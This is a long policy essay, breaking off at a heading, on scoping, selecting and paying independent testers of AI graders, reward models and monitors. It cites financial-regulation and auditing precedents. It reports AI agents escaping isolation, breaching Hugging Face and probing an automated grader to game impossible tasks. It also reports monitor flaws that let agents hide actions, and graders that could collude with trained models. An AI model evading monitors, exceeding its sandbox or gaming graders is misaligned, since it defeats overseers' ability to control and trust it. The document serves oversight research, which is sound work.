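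The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 26 requires the firms that authorities select to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. These tests simulate attacks on live systems using the methods of real attackers. The firm identifies all the systems that support its critical or important functions, including outsourced ones, and assesses which functions the test needs to cover. That assessment determines the precise scope, and the competent authority must validate it. Under Article 27, a firm that wants to use its own staff as testers needs the authority's approval, and the authority must check that the firm has avoided conflicts of interest in designing and running the test.

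DORA uses the firm's knowledge but doesn't let the firm make the final decision on scope. It also starts with functions and then identifies the systems behind them, much as an inventory built from decisions does. It includes outsourced parts, so a rented grader would be in scope.

The financial approach fits AI less well in other respects. Financial supervisors already know the firms they oversee and can notice when one leaves out a system, whereas few public bodies could tell that a developer had left a grader off its list. Financial law defines critical or important functions, but there is no comparable definition of which judging components matter. Testing every three years is far too infrequent for a monitor that changes every few weeks. The threat also differs. A bank's testers imitate criminals breaking in from outside, while the outputs that deceive a grader usually come from the model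 being graded.

### What an embedded assessment changes

Both precedents depend on someone outside the development team being able to find out what exists. Embedded assessments are the main attempt to make that possible in AI. In most earlier outside testing, evaluators sent requests to a model and read its answers. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can test internal systems directly, question staff, sit in on meetings, and read records such as incident logs. Comparing these sources is likely to reveal, for example, a monitor that appears in the logs but not in the official list.

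Other industries keep inspectors on site permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each nuclear plant, and the supervisor of national banks keeps staff at the largest ones. Evaluators with a similar presence at AI developers risk growing too close to their hosts, and Charnock and colleagues suggest rotation or outside review to counter this. The length of a test also affects its scope, because a tester who finds something odd in the last week before a fixed end date has to choose between investigating it and finishing the plan.

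Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to embedded assessments in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised an outside team "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of internal risk-assessment teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then made a similar promise.

### Who chose the focus in the 2026 agreements

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Transluce, METR, Apollo Research, and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, and Goodfire analyzes the internal workings of models.

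| Assessor | Outer limit | Focus within it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and saved training versions, with related training data and monitoring systems | Four claims about whether models subvert oversight |
| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | METR sets its own priorities |
| Transluce | A handful of models and selected alignment evaluations | Quality and coverage of those evaluations |
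| Goodfire | Internal models and training runs | Monitoring and debugging of training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's agreement with OpenAI shows the division of power most clearly. In October, METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behavior, meaning conduct that departs from what the developer intends. It wrote that independent experiments would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. The agreement covers one training run, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that this is less expansive than METR's proposal. METR decides what to look for within that run and the agreed access, which gives it managerial independence by IEEE 1012's test, but the overall scope is much narrower than it proposed.

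The pilot's subject matches Apollo Research's own research. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives Apollo's goal as finding out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls, and says that the pilot builds on earlier joint work with OpenAI. Apollo therefore probably had a real say in the questions. It has six people and four months for the pilot, under what it calls "scoped rules of access".

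Limits on evidence can still narrow the scope of the test. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it selects which of its staff Apollo can speak to. The magazine discloses that its parent organization has sued OpenAI, so it has a stake too.

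Access to employees matters because they can reveal what the test should cover. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that staff help evaluators find their blind spots. She adds that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, so an employee who thinks a grader is broken may prefer to say nothing.

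OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who are not on the list. More broadly, the company says it has given access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. That may be true, but OpenAI still decides which claims are key. The thezvi newsletter, which welcomes the program on balance, notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

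Anthropic's arrangement with METR began with a more limited pilot in March. Charnock and colleagues class it as ad hoc because the two sides agreed on a single engagement and only tentatively planned a follow-up. Under such terms, the developer controls the outer limit of testing by deciding whether there will be another engagement. Amodei's promise of ongoing access would remove that control. But an evaluator with a staff member's permissions still needs an explicit right to choose its questions, because staff normally work on what their managers assign.

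### Whether graders and reward models are inside

Adversarial tests have begun to cover monitors but have mostly left out graders and reward models. METR and Redwood's summer review covered OpenAI's internal monitoring system as it stood on or before July 21. It found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review and says it has since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed to a broader assessment of monitors by METR but have not settled its scope.

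None of the four assessments announced in November has a grader or reward model as its stated target. Transluce's comes closest, because it will study how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, and a grader's mistakes would affect the result. But a reviewer could judge an evaluation's coverage by reading its tasks and transcripts, without attacking the grader that scored them. For METR's assessment, OpenAI lists saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks and the monitoring records, but not the reward models and graders that scored those attempts.

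Apollo may end up examining graders for a different reason. Anyone investigating whether training rewarded subversion will eventually want to know what the grader rewarded, and Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favor a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues.

Charnock and colleagues leave models that evaluate other models out of their proposal, but address them indirectly under model alignment. They warn that graders used in training can be fooled or biased and might even cooperate with the model in training to hide its faults, and they suggest that evaluators examine whether developers can trust graders not to collude. An organizer who wants graders tested should therefore name each one in the scope, because the owner can satisfy a request for "alignment evaluations" without opening any grader to testing.

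### A procedure for setting the scope

DORA's division of labor, in which the owner proposes the scope and someone without a stake validates it, is a sensible starting point. It can be combined with Kalkar and colleagues' recorded plan and request log, and with Charnock and colleagues' presumption of access. The validator could be a public authority where a competent one exists. Elsewhere it might be a second evaluation organization or a committee of the developer's board. For example, Transluce can take access disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Such a committee has a stake of its own, but it is somewhat removed from the team that built the grader.

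1. The owner proposes a scope from the full inventory. It marks every component as in or out and gives a reason for each one it leaves out, starting with those that rank highest.
2. The tester sees the whole inventory, including the excluded rows, and may add components. It then writes a plan that names each component's version, instructions and threshold, the question to answer, and the evidence needed to answer it.
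3. The validator compares the proposal with the plan and rules on every component that the tester wants and the owner has excluded. All three sign the result before testing starts.
4. During the test, the tester gets what it requests unless the owner refuses in writing within a fixed time, perhaps three working days. Silence counts as consent.
5. A refusal has to name the specific harm that access would cause, explain why supervision or a company laptop wouldn't prevent it, and offer an alternative. A named person outside the owning team signs it.
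6. If the tester rejects the alternative, the validator decides. If the owner still won't comply, the tester records "insufficient evidence" for the affected question.
7. The tester may follow a finding into a neighboring component after notifying the validator, and keeps its legal protection while the validator considers the extension. Nobody may narrow the scope without the validator's consent.

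Requiring the owner to name a specific harm matters because the usual grounds for excluding a component are broad. Intellectual property covers nearly everything a developer owns, including every judging component in the inventory. Security is a better reason when the owner can say what would leak and how.

A log for a test at the hypothetical developer might contain these entries:

| Request | Owner's answer | Alternative offered | Outcome | Effect on findings |
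|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions given to the safety evaluation grader | Granted | None needed | Tester receives them | None |
| 2,000 graded answers on biological weapons | Refused, because copies could spread dangerous details | Reading them on a company laptop under supervision | Tester accepts | Slower work, no gap |
| Tests on agents that work on model training | Refused, because transcripts would reveal training methods | A summary by the security team | Validator rejects the summary, owner still refuses | Insufficient evidence for these agents |

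The last entry can change the result a good deal. Suppose the testers had planned to plant 500 harmful actions, 100 in each of five kinds of agent traffic, and the refusal removes one kind. The monitor catches 360 of the remaining 400, or 90%. On all 500, it would have caught between 360 and 460, or 72% to 92%. The 90% figure, which the owner will want to quote, is a fair estimate for the full plan only if the missing traffic resembles the rest, and that is hard to assume when the owner chose what to leave out.

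## Choosing components within a limited budget

Under a fair scope, testers can attack any judging component that matters, but they won't have time to attack every one. Someone has to choose which few to test, and if that person has a stake in the result, their choice can determine it before testing begins.

### Why no test covers everything

Suppose each of the hypothetical developer's eight components exists in three versions and handles five kinds of traffic, which makes 120 combinations. If one tester needs three weeks for each, testing them all will take 360 weeks, or about seven years, and the developer will have replaced most of the components long before then.

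More testers would shorten the job, but few people can do it. Charnock and colleagues expect embedded assessments to strain evaluators more than developers, because there are few qualified organizations and they may have to take staff off other work. Developers also have to spend time vetting outsiders, providing them with company laptops and escorting them. Computing adds to the cost when testers have to generate or read thousands of long transcripts, and some material is secret, so testers can't get access to it whatever their budget.

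These limits leave readers ignorant about the untested components but don't by themselves mislead them. If the choice is unrelated to quality, the tested components should resemble the untested ones, and readers can cautiously generalize to the rest. But even an honest owner can choose components that aren't representative. The grader with full documentation and a helpful team is the easiest to hand to outsiders, and it is probably also the one the developer has maintained best.

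### How the choice changes the odds

Suppose that two of the eight components are weak, the budget covers three tests, and a test always finds a weakness if there is one. If the organizer picks three components at random, the chance that the first is sound is 6/8. If it is, the chance that the second is sound is 5/7, and if both are, the chance that the third is sound is 4/6. Multiplying these gives a 36% chance of missing both weak components, so the tests find at least one 64% of the time.

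An owner who knows which components are weak can bring that figure down a long way:

| How the three components are chosen | Chance of missing both weak ones | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all eight | 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 = 36% | 64% |
| Informed owner picks all three | 100% | 0% |
| Informed owner picks two sound ones, third drawn from the other six | 4/6 = 67% | 33% |
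| Informed owner excludes two, three drawn from the other six | 100% | 0% |
| Informed owner excludes one, three drawn from the other seven | 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 57% | 43% |
| Uninformed owner picks all three | 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 = 36% | 64% |

Here, the right to exclude only two components benefits the owner as much as picking every target would. The owner's influence is also harder to spot, because the published report can truthfully state that the testers drew lots.

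An owner who doesn't know which components are weak does no worse than a random draw when picking three to test. The owner's choice can do damage when it knows where the weaknesses are and has a stake in the result, so an organizer should ask which private tests the owner ran before it proposed any targets. An owner who wanted to find the faults could use the same knowledge to send the testers straight to both weak components.

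Real tests also miss weaknesses. If each test finds an existing weakness only half the time, the chance of finding at least one with a random draw drops from 64% to 35%. (Of the 56 possible sets of three components, 30 contain one weak component and 6 contain both, so the chance is (30 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.75) / 56.) Even perfect tests would find both weak components in only 6 of the 56 sets, or 11%, so a developer that fixes the one fault its testers found shouldn't assume that the other components are sound.

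A clean result is informative only to the extent that the test could have found a weakness. Three clean tests on randomly chosen components are mildly reassuring about how many components are weak. If an owner who knew which components were weak chose all three, the tests were always going to come out clean, so they provide no evidence about the other five.

### Whether readers can treat silence as bad news

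In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published arguments which suggest that this problem should solve itself. Suppose that sellers know the quality of their goods, which is spread evenly from 0 to 100. They can prove it at no cost or stay silent, but they can't lie. If buyers assume that a silent seller's goods are average, at 50, every seller above 50 gains by proving their quality. The remaining silent sellers then average 25, so everyone above 25 gains by proving theirs too. This repeats until only the worst sellers are silent, and buyers are right to assume that a silent seller's goods are the worst.

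This argument depends on conditions that components acting as judges mostly don't meet. If those conditions held, readers should treat any component that a developer keeps from testers as weak. The developer would then want to open all but its worst components to testing, and nobody would need rules about who chooses.

Readers can't draw any conclusion from the absence of a component, such as a grader, if they don't know it exists. This is one reason to publish an inventory of components.

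To conclude from an owner's silence that a component is weak, readers also have to know that the owner has a test result. Suppose a quarter of all components are weak, and owners have privately tested half of them and publish only the good results. Out of 1,000 components, 500 are untested, and 125 of those are weak. Of the 500 tested components, owners publish results for the 375 sound ones and withhold them for the 125 weak ones. That leaves 625 components without a published result, of which 250, or 40%, are weak. Silence therefore raises the chance of a weakness from 25% to 40%, but an owner can tolerate that much suspicion. If readers knew that owners had tested every component, they could conclude that any component without a published result was weak.

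Disclosure also has to be easy and low-risk. An outside test takes staff time and may reveal how a monitor works, so the owner of a sound monitor can have an innocent reason to refuse one. The owner of a weak monitor can give the same reason, and readers can't tell the two cases apart.

Finally, the argument depends on someone acting on the inference, and most of a chatbot's users won't. It works best when that someone is a regulator or a large customer who has the full list of components and knows which ones the owner has already tested.

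### Publishing the best of many tests

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when companies test privately and publish selectively on the voting site Chatbot Arena. They combined several sets of records covering about 2 million head-to-head contests, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 random contests in early 2025 to find models that companies were testing under false names.

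Researchers found that a leaderboard site let some companies test several private versions of a model at once without having to publish the scores. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10 between January and March. The researchers saw no private versions from academic laboratories, and they believe the site told only certain providers about the option.

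Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when the versions are equally good. Suppose N versions share a true score β, and each measured score differs from β by a random error with standard deviation σ. The highest measured score then averages β + cσ, where c grows with N. For normally distributed errors, c is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. If σ is 10 points, the highest score exceeds the true score by an average of about 6, 15 and 20 points, respectively.

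Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the company Cohere, and the copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not unusual, but a company that could withdraw the lower score would still have moved up four places. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The simulations are less convincing because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

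Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose that their experience of submitting its models prompted the study. The leaderboard's operator, LMArena, publicly disputed the findings. It called the simulations flawed and said it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so a company can't simply report its best private result.

That defense is partly sound. If the published score rests mostly on votes cast after the release, the part due to luck shrinks as votes accumulate. But a company that chose a version because the site's voters really did prefer it keeps that advantage, and a rival that could submit only one version had no chance to choose this way.

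An owner can use the same method to make a monitor look better. Suppose a monitor truly catches 80% of harmful actions, and five outside teams each try 100 actions on it. Each team's result has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and on average the highest of the five results is about 85%. An owner who publishes only that result overstates the monitor's catch rate by about 5 points. Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing every submitted score and limiting private versions, for example to three at a time for each company. For monitors and graders, the equivalent is to register each test before it starts, so that owners can't hide the unfavorable ones.

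### What real reviews covered

METR's March 2026 pilot at Anthropic had one tester for three weeks and covered only some of the company's monitors of internal agents. The tester found gaps in both reliability and coverage. These results are useful for the monitors the tester attacked, but they don't show whether the others are reliable, and the pilot didn't include Anthropic's graders or reward models.

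METR tried a broader approach at about the same time. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. An evaluator with a fixed staff has to choose between covering many companies and examining one company's components closely.

The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 led to a third kind of review, one prompted by a failure. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from each other and from the internet, but they found ways around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. They seem to have mainly sought information about how the evaluation's automated grader worked, because many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

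OpenAI's reasoning monitors weren't running on these evaluations because, according to its technical report, the company had focused this monitoring more on internal coding work than on research. An outside test in June could have found the monitors highly accurate on coding transcripts and missed this gap in coverage. Testers who choose a monitor also need to choose which traffic to test it on, including traffic it is supposed to cover but might not.

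According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI also says it used hindsight during its investigation to make its monitor better at catching this kind of behavior, so the claim may not hold for the monitors it had in July. The METR investigation didn't check the claim because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the agreed questions.

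Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee carried out that investigation in six days over three visits. OpenAI provided the roughly $400,000 of computing credits for free, and METR took no fee. OpenAI set the review period, June 26 to July 13, which left out the agents' unauthorized message boards in May and the break-in at OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13.

For the first two visits, the reviewers worked from a selection of the records, about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Before the third visit, OpenAI ran a broader search for agents that had used the main message board and found 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. METR writes that each return visit substantially deepened its understanding, and it credits OpenAI with being forthcoming.

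The reviewers could not tell from their targeted search alone how much it had missed, so they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though gaps within the transcripts raised the missing share to nearly 10%.

Even so, the access fell short of METR's own standard. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a thorough investigation needs complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, searches of the training data and the ability to run every model involved. The reviewers spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received most of the transcripts. They couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted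 it, and how the behavior arose in training was outside the review's scope. They also had too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of it to AI agents, which made mistakes that the reviewers sometimes took a while to notice.

### Choosing by risk, by lot or by event

An organizer can assign testers to the components where a fault would do the most harm, choose components at random, or test after an event such as an incident or a new version.

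Choosing components by risk is the right way to start spending a small budget, but the owner can predict the choices. Suppose there are eight components and three tests, and the owner knows that two of the tests will go to the two highest-ranked components. The owner makes sure that both are sound, which is a real benefit because they are the most important. But if two of the other six are weak and the third test goes to one of those six at random, it has only a 33% chance of finding a weakness. The ranking also reflects what people already believe about the components, so it won't direct a test to a faulty component that everyone wrongly considers minor.

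Choosing components by lottery prevents the owner from predicting which ones will be tested, and it lets readers draw conclusions about the untested ones. The objection is that a lottery wastes effort. With equal odds, it is as likely to pick the hypothetical developer's capability benchmark grader, whose errors the developer can correct by regrading saved answers, as the monitor that watches its agents. Weighting the odds by the risk score mostly answers this objection and still gives every component a chance of being tested.

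The owner must not be able to repeat the draw until it likes the result. The organizer can fix the list of components and give each one a block of numbers, then pick the component using a number published later by a public source, such as a national lottery. Anyone can then check the result.

Testers can use incidents and changes to decide where to look. Charnock and colleagues propose continuous assessments, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Where continuous assessment isn't possible yet, they would accept periodic reviews with follow-ups after such events. They also describe unannounced visits when the evaluator chooses, which would give the owner less time to prepare.

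This method works only if somebody recognizes the event. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to the technical report, a security tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced it to agents that were using a software server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 5, after the server had failed, investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and blocked the weaknesses it knew of. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and by July 8 the agents were back on the internet.

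The June alert wouldn't have triggered a test of the monitors if testing had depended on OpenAI declaring a serious incident. Organizers should therefore write down the triggers in advance and make them as mechanical as possible. Triggers could include a new underlying model, a changed threshold, or any security alert that staff trace to an evaluation. Someone outside the owning team should see the log of alerts. Some faults will never produce an event that triggers a test. For example, a grader that is too generous sets off no alarm and prompts no complaints.

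Each method covers a gap in the others, so a mix is better than any one of them. With three tests, the hypothetical developer could proceed as follows:

1. The first test goes to the highest-ranked component. The safety evaluation grader and the monitor of internal agents both score 9, but the grader has gone longer without an outside attack, so it goes first.
2. The organizer draws the second from the other seven, weighted by risk score. Their scores add up to 39, so the monitor's chance is 9/39, or 23%. Each component that scores 6 has a 15% chance, and each that scores 3 has an 8% chance.
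3. The third waits for the first event that meets a written trigger. If none has occurred two-thirds of the way through the period, the organizer makes another weighted draw.

Suppose there is no event, and both weak components are among the seven that didn't get the first test. With equal weights, two random draws find at least one of them 52% of the time (1 − 5/7 × 4/6), compared with 33% if the second test had also gone to a predictable and sound component. The mix does worse when the ranking is right and the second-ranked component is weak, because the random draws might miss a component that the ranking would have been certain to test. An organizer with good evidence for the ranking, such as a recent near miss, could reasonably assign two of the three tests by risk.

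The owner's knowledge is still useful, so an owner who suspects that a component is weak should be able to request and pay for an extra test of it, but not to exchange it for one of the three.

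## Choosing and paying the testers

An organizer who has chosen which judging components to test also needs testers who know enough to find faults and have no strong reason to overlook them. Few organizations meet both conditions, because most people who understand a company's graders and monitors learned about them by working for or with the company.

### Five kinds of tester

| Tester | What it knows | What it stands to gain | Who can dismiss it |
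|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | The code, the training records and past failures | Salary, promotion, often company shares | Its employer |
| Paid contractor | Methods learned from other clients, and what the developer shows it | The fee and the next contract | The developer, by not renewing |
| Self-funded nonprofit | Its own research, and what the developer shows it | Reputation, donations, continued access | Donors can stop its money; the developer can stop its access |
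| Rival developer | How to build similar components, but little about this one | A competitor's public embarrassment, or gentle treatment in return | The developer, by stopping its access |
| Government institute | Security expertise that companies may lack | Political support, good relations with industry | Ministers control its budget; the developer can refuse access unless a law compels it |

Besides their knowledge, internal teams have the advantage of being able to speak frankly in private. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, wrote in *Independent Evaluations*, part of a 2024 report, that pressure to open up to outsiders may discourage a company from examining itself rigorously, though it still thought self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, reports in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that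 its members' internal teams assess capabilities and safeguards, and that third parties complement this work where the developer considers it appropriate.

An internal tester can also lose their job. OpenAI said that Mikita Balesni and the two other safety researchers it fired in October 2026 had broken its rules on sensitive information. But CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Balesni and one of the others believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Either account gives their former colleagues a reason to be careful.

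A contractor's findings may affect its future income even if its current fee is fixed. Suppose the next contract is worth $1 million, and a harsh report lowers the contractor's chance of winning it from 80% to 50%. The report then costs the contractor $300,000 on average. A nonprofit that funds its own testing avoids this loss but still needs the developer's permission to test again. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften or avoid findings that could endanger their access to future models.

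Developers can also influence which people within an outside organization do the testing. Mother Jones reports that in many of its 2026 agreements with outside assessors, OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. This means a developer can exclude a researcher it finds inconvenient while still contracting with that researcher's organization.

Some assessors don't fit neatly into one row of the table. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, likens Goodfire's assessment to contract work for OpenAI, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. It also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence of independence, but a possible buyer has a different kind of influence from an ordinary client.

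### What rivals found when they tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tried the fourth arrangement in summer 2025. Each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and in August they published their results under the shared title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

Anthropic and OpenAI each reported strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in most of its simulated tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models respected the order of priority among instructions well. On OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, but OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and made more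 false statements.

These results suggest that rivals can test each other seriously, though each company knew the other's report would come out at the same time. That gave each a reason to go easy on the other as well as a reason to be thorough, and readers can't tell how much either affected the reports. The companies also had far more practice with their own models than with each other's, so the comparison wasn't quite even.

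The exercise didn't test the components that judge AI outputs. Each company brought its own evaluations and the automated graders that scored many of them, but neither let the other attack its reward models or internal monitors. A developer has good reason to keep a reward model private, because the model contains much of what the developer has learned about training. Rivals are therefore most useful for checking a grader that its owner is willing to share, or for regrading saved answers with their own grader.

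Government institutes don't compete with developers, and some can draw on national security expertise. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its US counterpart is considerably smaller. Governments publish little of what they find, although the British institute publishes more than most. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country also has a stake in how safe those companies look.

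### An experiment in which the client no longer chose the auditor

The best evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid affects their findings comes from pollution audits. In Gujarat, India, certain industrial plants had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants.

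The researchers left about half of the plants under the old system and changed four things for the others:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the plants and measured the same emissions again.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed with the repeat measurements earned more.

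Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but the true figure was 59%. Even if every violation they reported was real, they reported only about 12% of the violations (7/59). Many of their readings clustered just below the legal limit, and there is no reason to expect real emissions to cluster there.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more truthfully under the new terms, so the improvement didn't come merely from picking more honest firms. Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants differ) compared with the other group, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

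The researchers changed the four conditions together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the central pool and how much from the repeat measurements. This matters for AI because rechecks would be much easier to introduce than a new system of payment.

Rechecks suit some of the work on judging components. Suppose a tester tests a monitor on 500 harmful actions and records 25 of the results incorrectly. If a second tester reruns a random 100 of those actions on the same version, the sample has a better than 99% chance of including at least one of the 25. A first tester who knows this has a strong reason to record results correctly.

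A recheck can't show which attacks the first tester never thought of or chose not to try. Two honest and capable testers will often find different faults in the same grader, whereas two honest engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. Paying AI testers for accuracy is also harder than it was in Gujarat, because nobody knows the true number of faults. Paying them for each fault they find would give them an incentive to report too many instead of too few.

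The old system in Gujarat was also unusually corrupt. Auditors there seem to have invented numbers, and nothing suggests that AI evaluators do the same, so the 80% figure can't be used as a forecast for AI. The finding that an auditor's terms of work can change what the same auditor reports does carry over.

### Bias in honest testers

Most AI testers care about their reputations and would never invent a result. Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that such people can still become biased through "moral seduction", in which an auditor comes to see ambiguous matters the client's way over a long series of small judgments, without ever deciding to mislead anyone. Threatening auditors with punishment does little to reduce a bias they don't notice.

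Their article is theoretical, but a related experiment supports it. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) reports on 139 auditors at a large accounting firm who read five ambiguous cases. Half imagined that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and the other half imagined working for a different company that did business with it. The first group was on average 30% more likely to find that the accounts complied with the rules, even though nobody paid them to reach that conclusion and no real client would see it.

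The study used an imagined client, which is a weak substitute for a real one, so it can't show how large the effect would be in practice. But its task resembles a common one in AI testing more closely than measuring smoke does. Testers often have to decide whether a monitor missed something harmful or merely odd, and either judgment may be defensible. There is much less room for this kind of bias when the right answer is clear, as when a grader marks a wrong sum as correct.

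Credit ratings show what can happen when the client can also choose among evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the securities they sold. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency would go to another, and risky mortgage securities ended up with top ratings. The agencies' models also rested on poor assumptions about house prices, so the payment system was probably not the only cause.

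AI developers have less need to shop around for a lenient auditor today, because hardly anyone requires them to be audited. That will change as laws start to require audits, since a developer that must present a favorable report every year will value a lenient auditor far more than a developer that can decline to be tested.

### What current rules require

Several standards and laws now say something about the independence of AI evaluators. None was written mainly for judging components.

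| Text | Force | What it asks for on independence | Whether it reaches judging components |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard for evaluators | Disclosure of conflicts, including financial dependence; pay that doesn't depend on results | Only if the parties put them in scope |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Proposal | Limits on shares, income from one client, side business and job changes | Possibly, because it covers whole companies and their internal systems |
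| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Voluntary, with legal benefits for signatories | Independent external evaluators, if the developer can find qualified ones | Indirectly, when an evaluation relies on them |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | A yearly audit by qualified, independent third parties | Indirectly, through assessments of catastrophic risk |
| California SB 813 | Law, but developers need not use it | Proof of independence before the state designates a verification organization | No specific duty |
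| California AB 1405 | Law | Registration of AI auditors by 2029 | No specific duty |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Encouragement to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator | No specific duty |

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluation organizations including METR and Transluce founded in December 2025. Brundage and colleagues also cite the standard for the principle that evaluators should be free to choose their own methods. One member, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, says it helped write the standard, has adopted it and meets it. Professions often begin by writing their own rules, and evaluators know well which terms developers try to impose. But a standard that evaluators write and certify themselves against needs an outside check, as a grader does.

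Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal on personal and financial ties. A lead auditor should hold no shares directly in the company under audit and should disclose indirect holdings, such as an index fund that includes the company. Other members of the team may own shares if they disclose them. The rule is looser for them because many experts on advanced AI hold shares in the companies that built it, and former employees of a private company often can't sell theirs quickly.

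Brundage and colleagues make a similar concession for people who have just left a developer. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many of them, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task under someone else's leadership. Brundage and colleagues recognize that the lead auditor might then act as a front for the person doing the real work. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which research on financial audits has linked to better results. For a monitor or grader, it also seems necessary to bar former employees from testing any component they helped to build, however narrow the task.

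Brundage and colleagues' rule on income is harder to apply. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. An evaluator would need at least seven equal clients to stay under 15% and ten to get down to 10%, but there are few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators may have to earn money elsewhere.

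Developers that sign the European code agree to outside evaluation, but Appendix 3.5 makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that has searched and failed to find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is fair to a developer that has really looked, but it also means that the same shortage of evaluators lowers the standard developers have to meet.

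According to Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the three state laws, Illinois requires large developers to undergo audits, while California's two laws bind only the auditors. A conscientious Illinois auditor would ask how the developer's graders and monitors produced the evidence in its risk assessment, but nothing in the summary requires the auditor to test them adversarially.

### Anthropic's payment of Accenture

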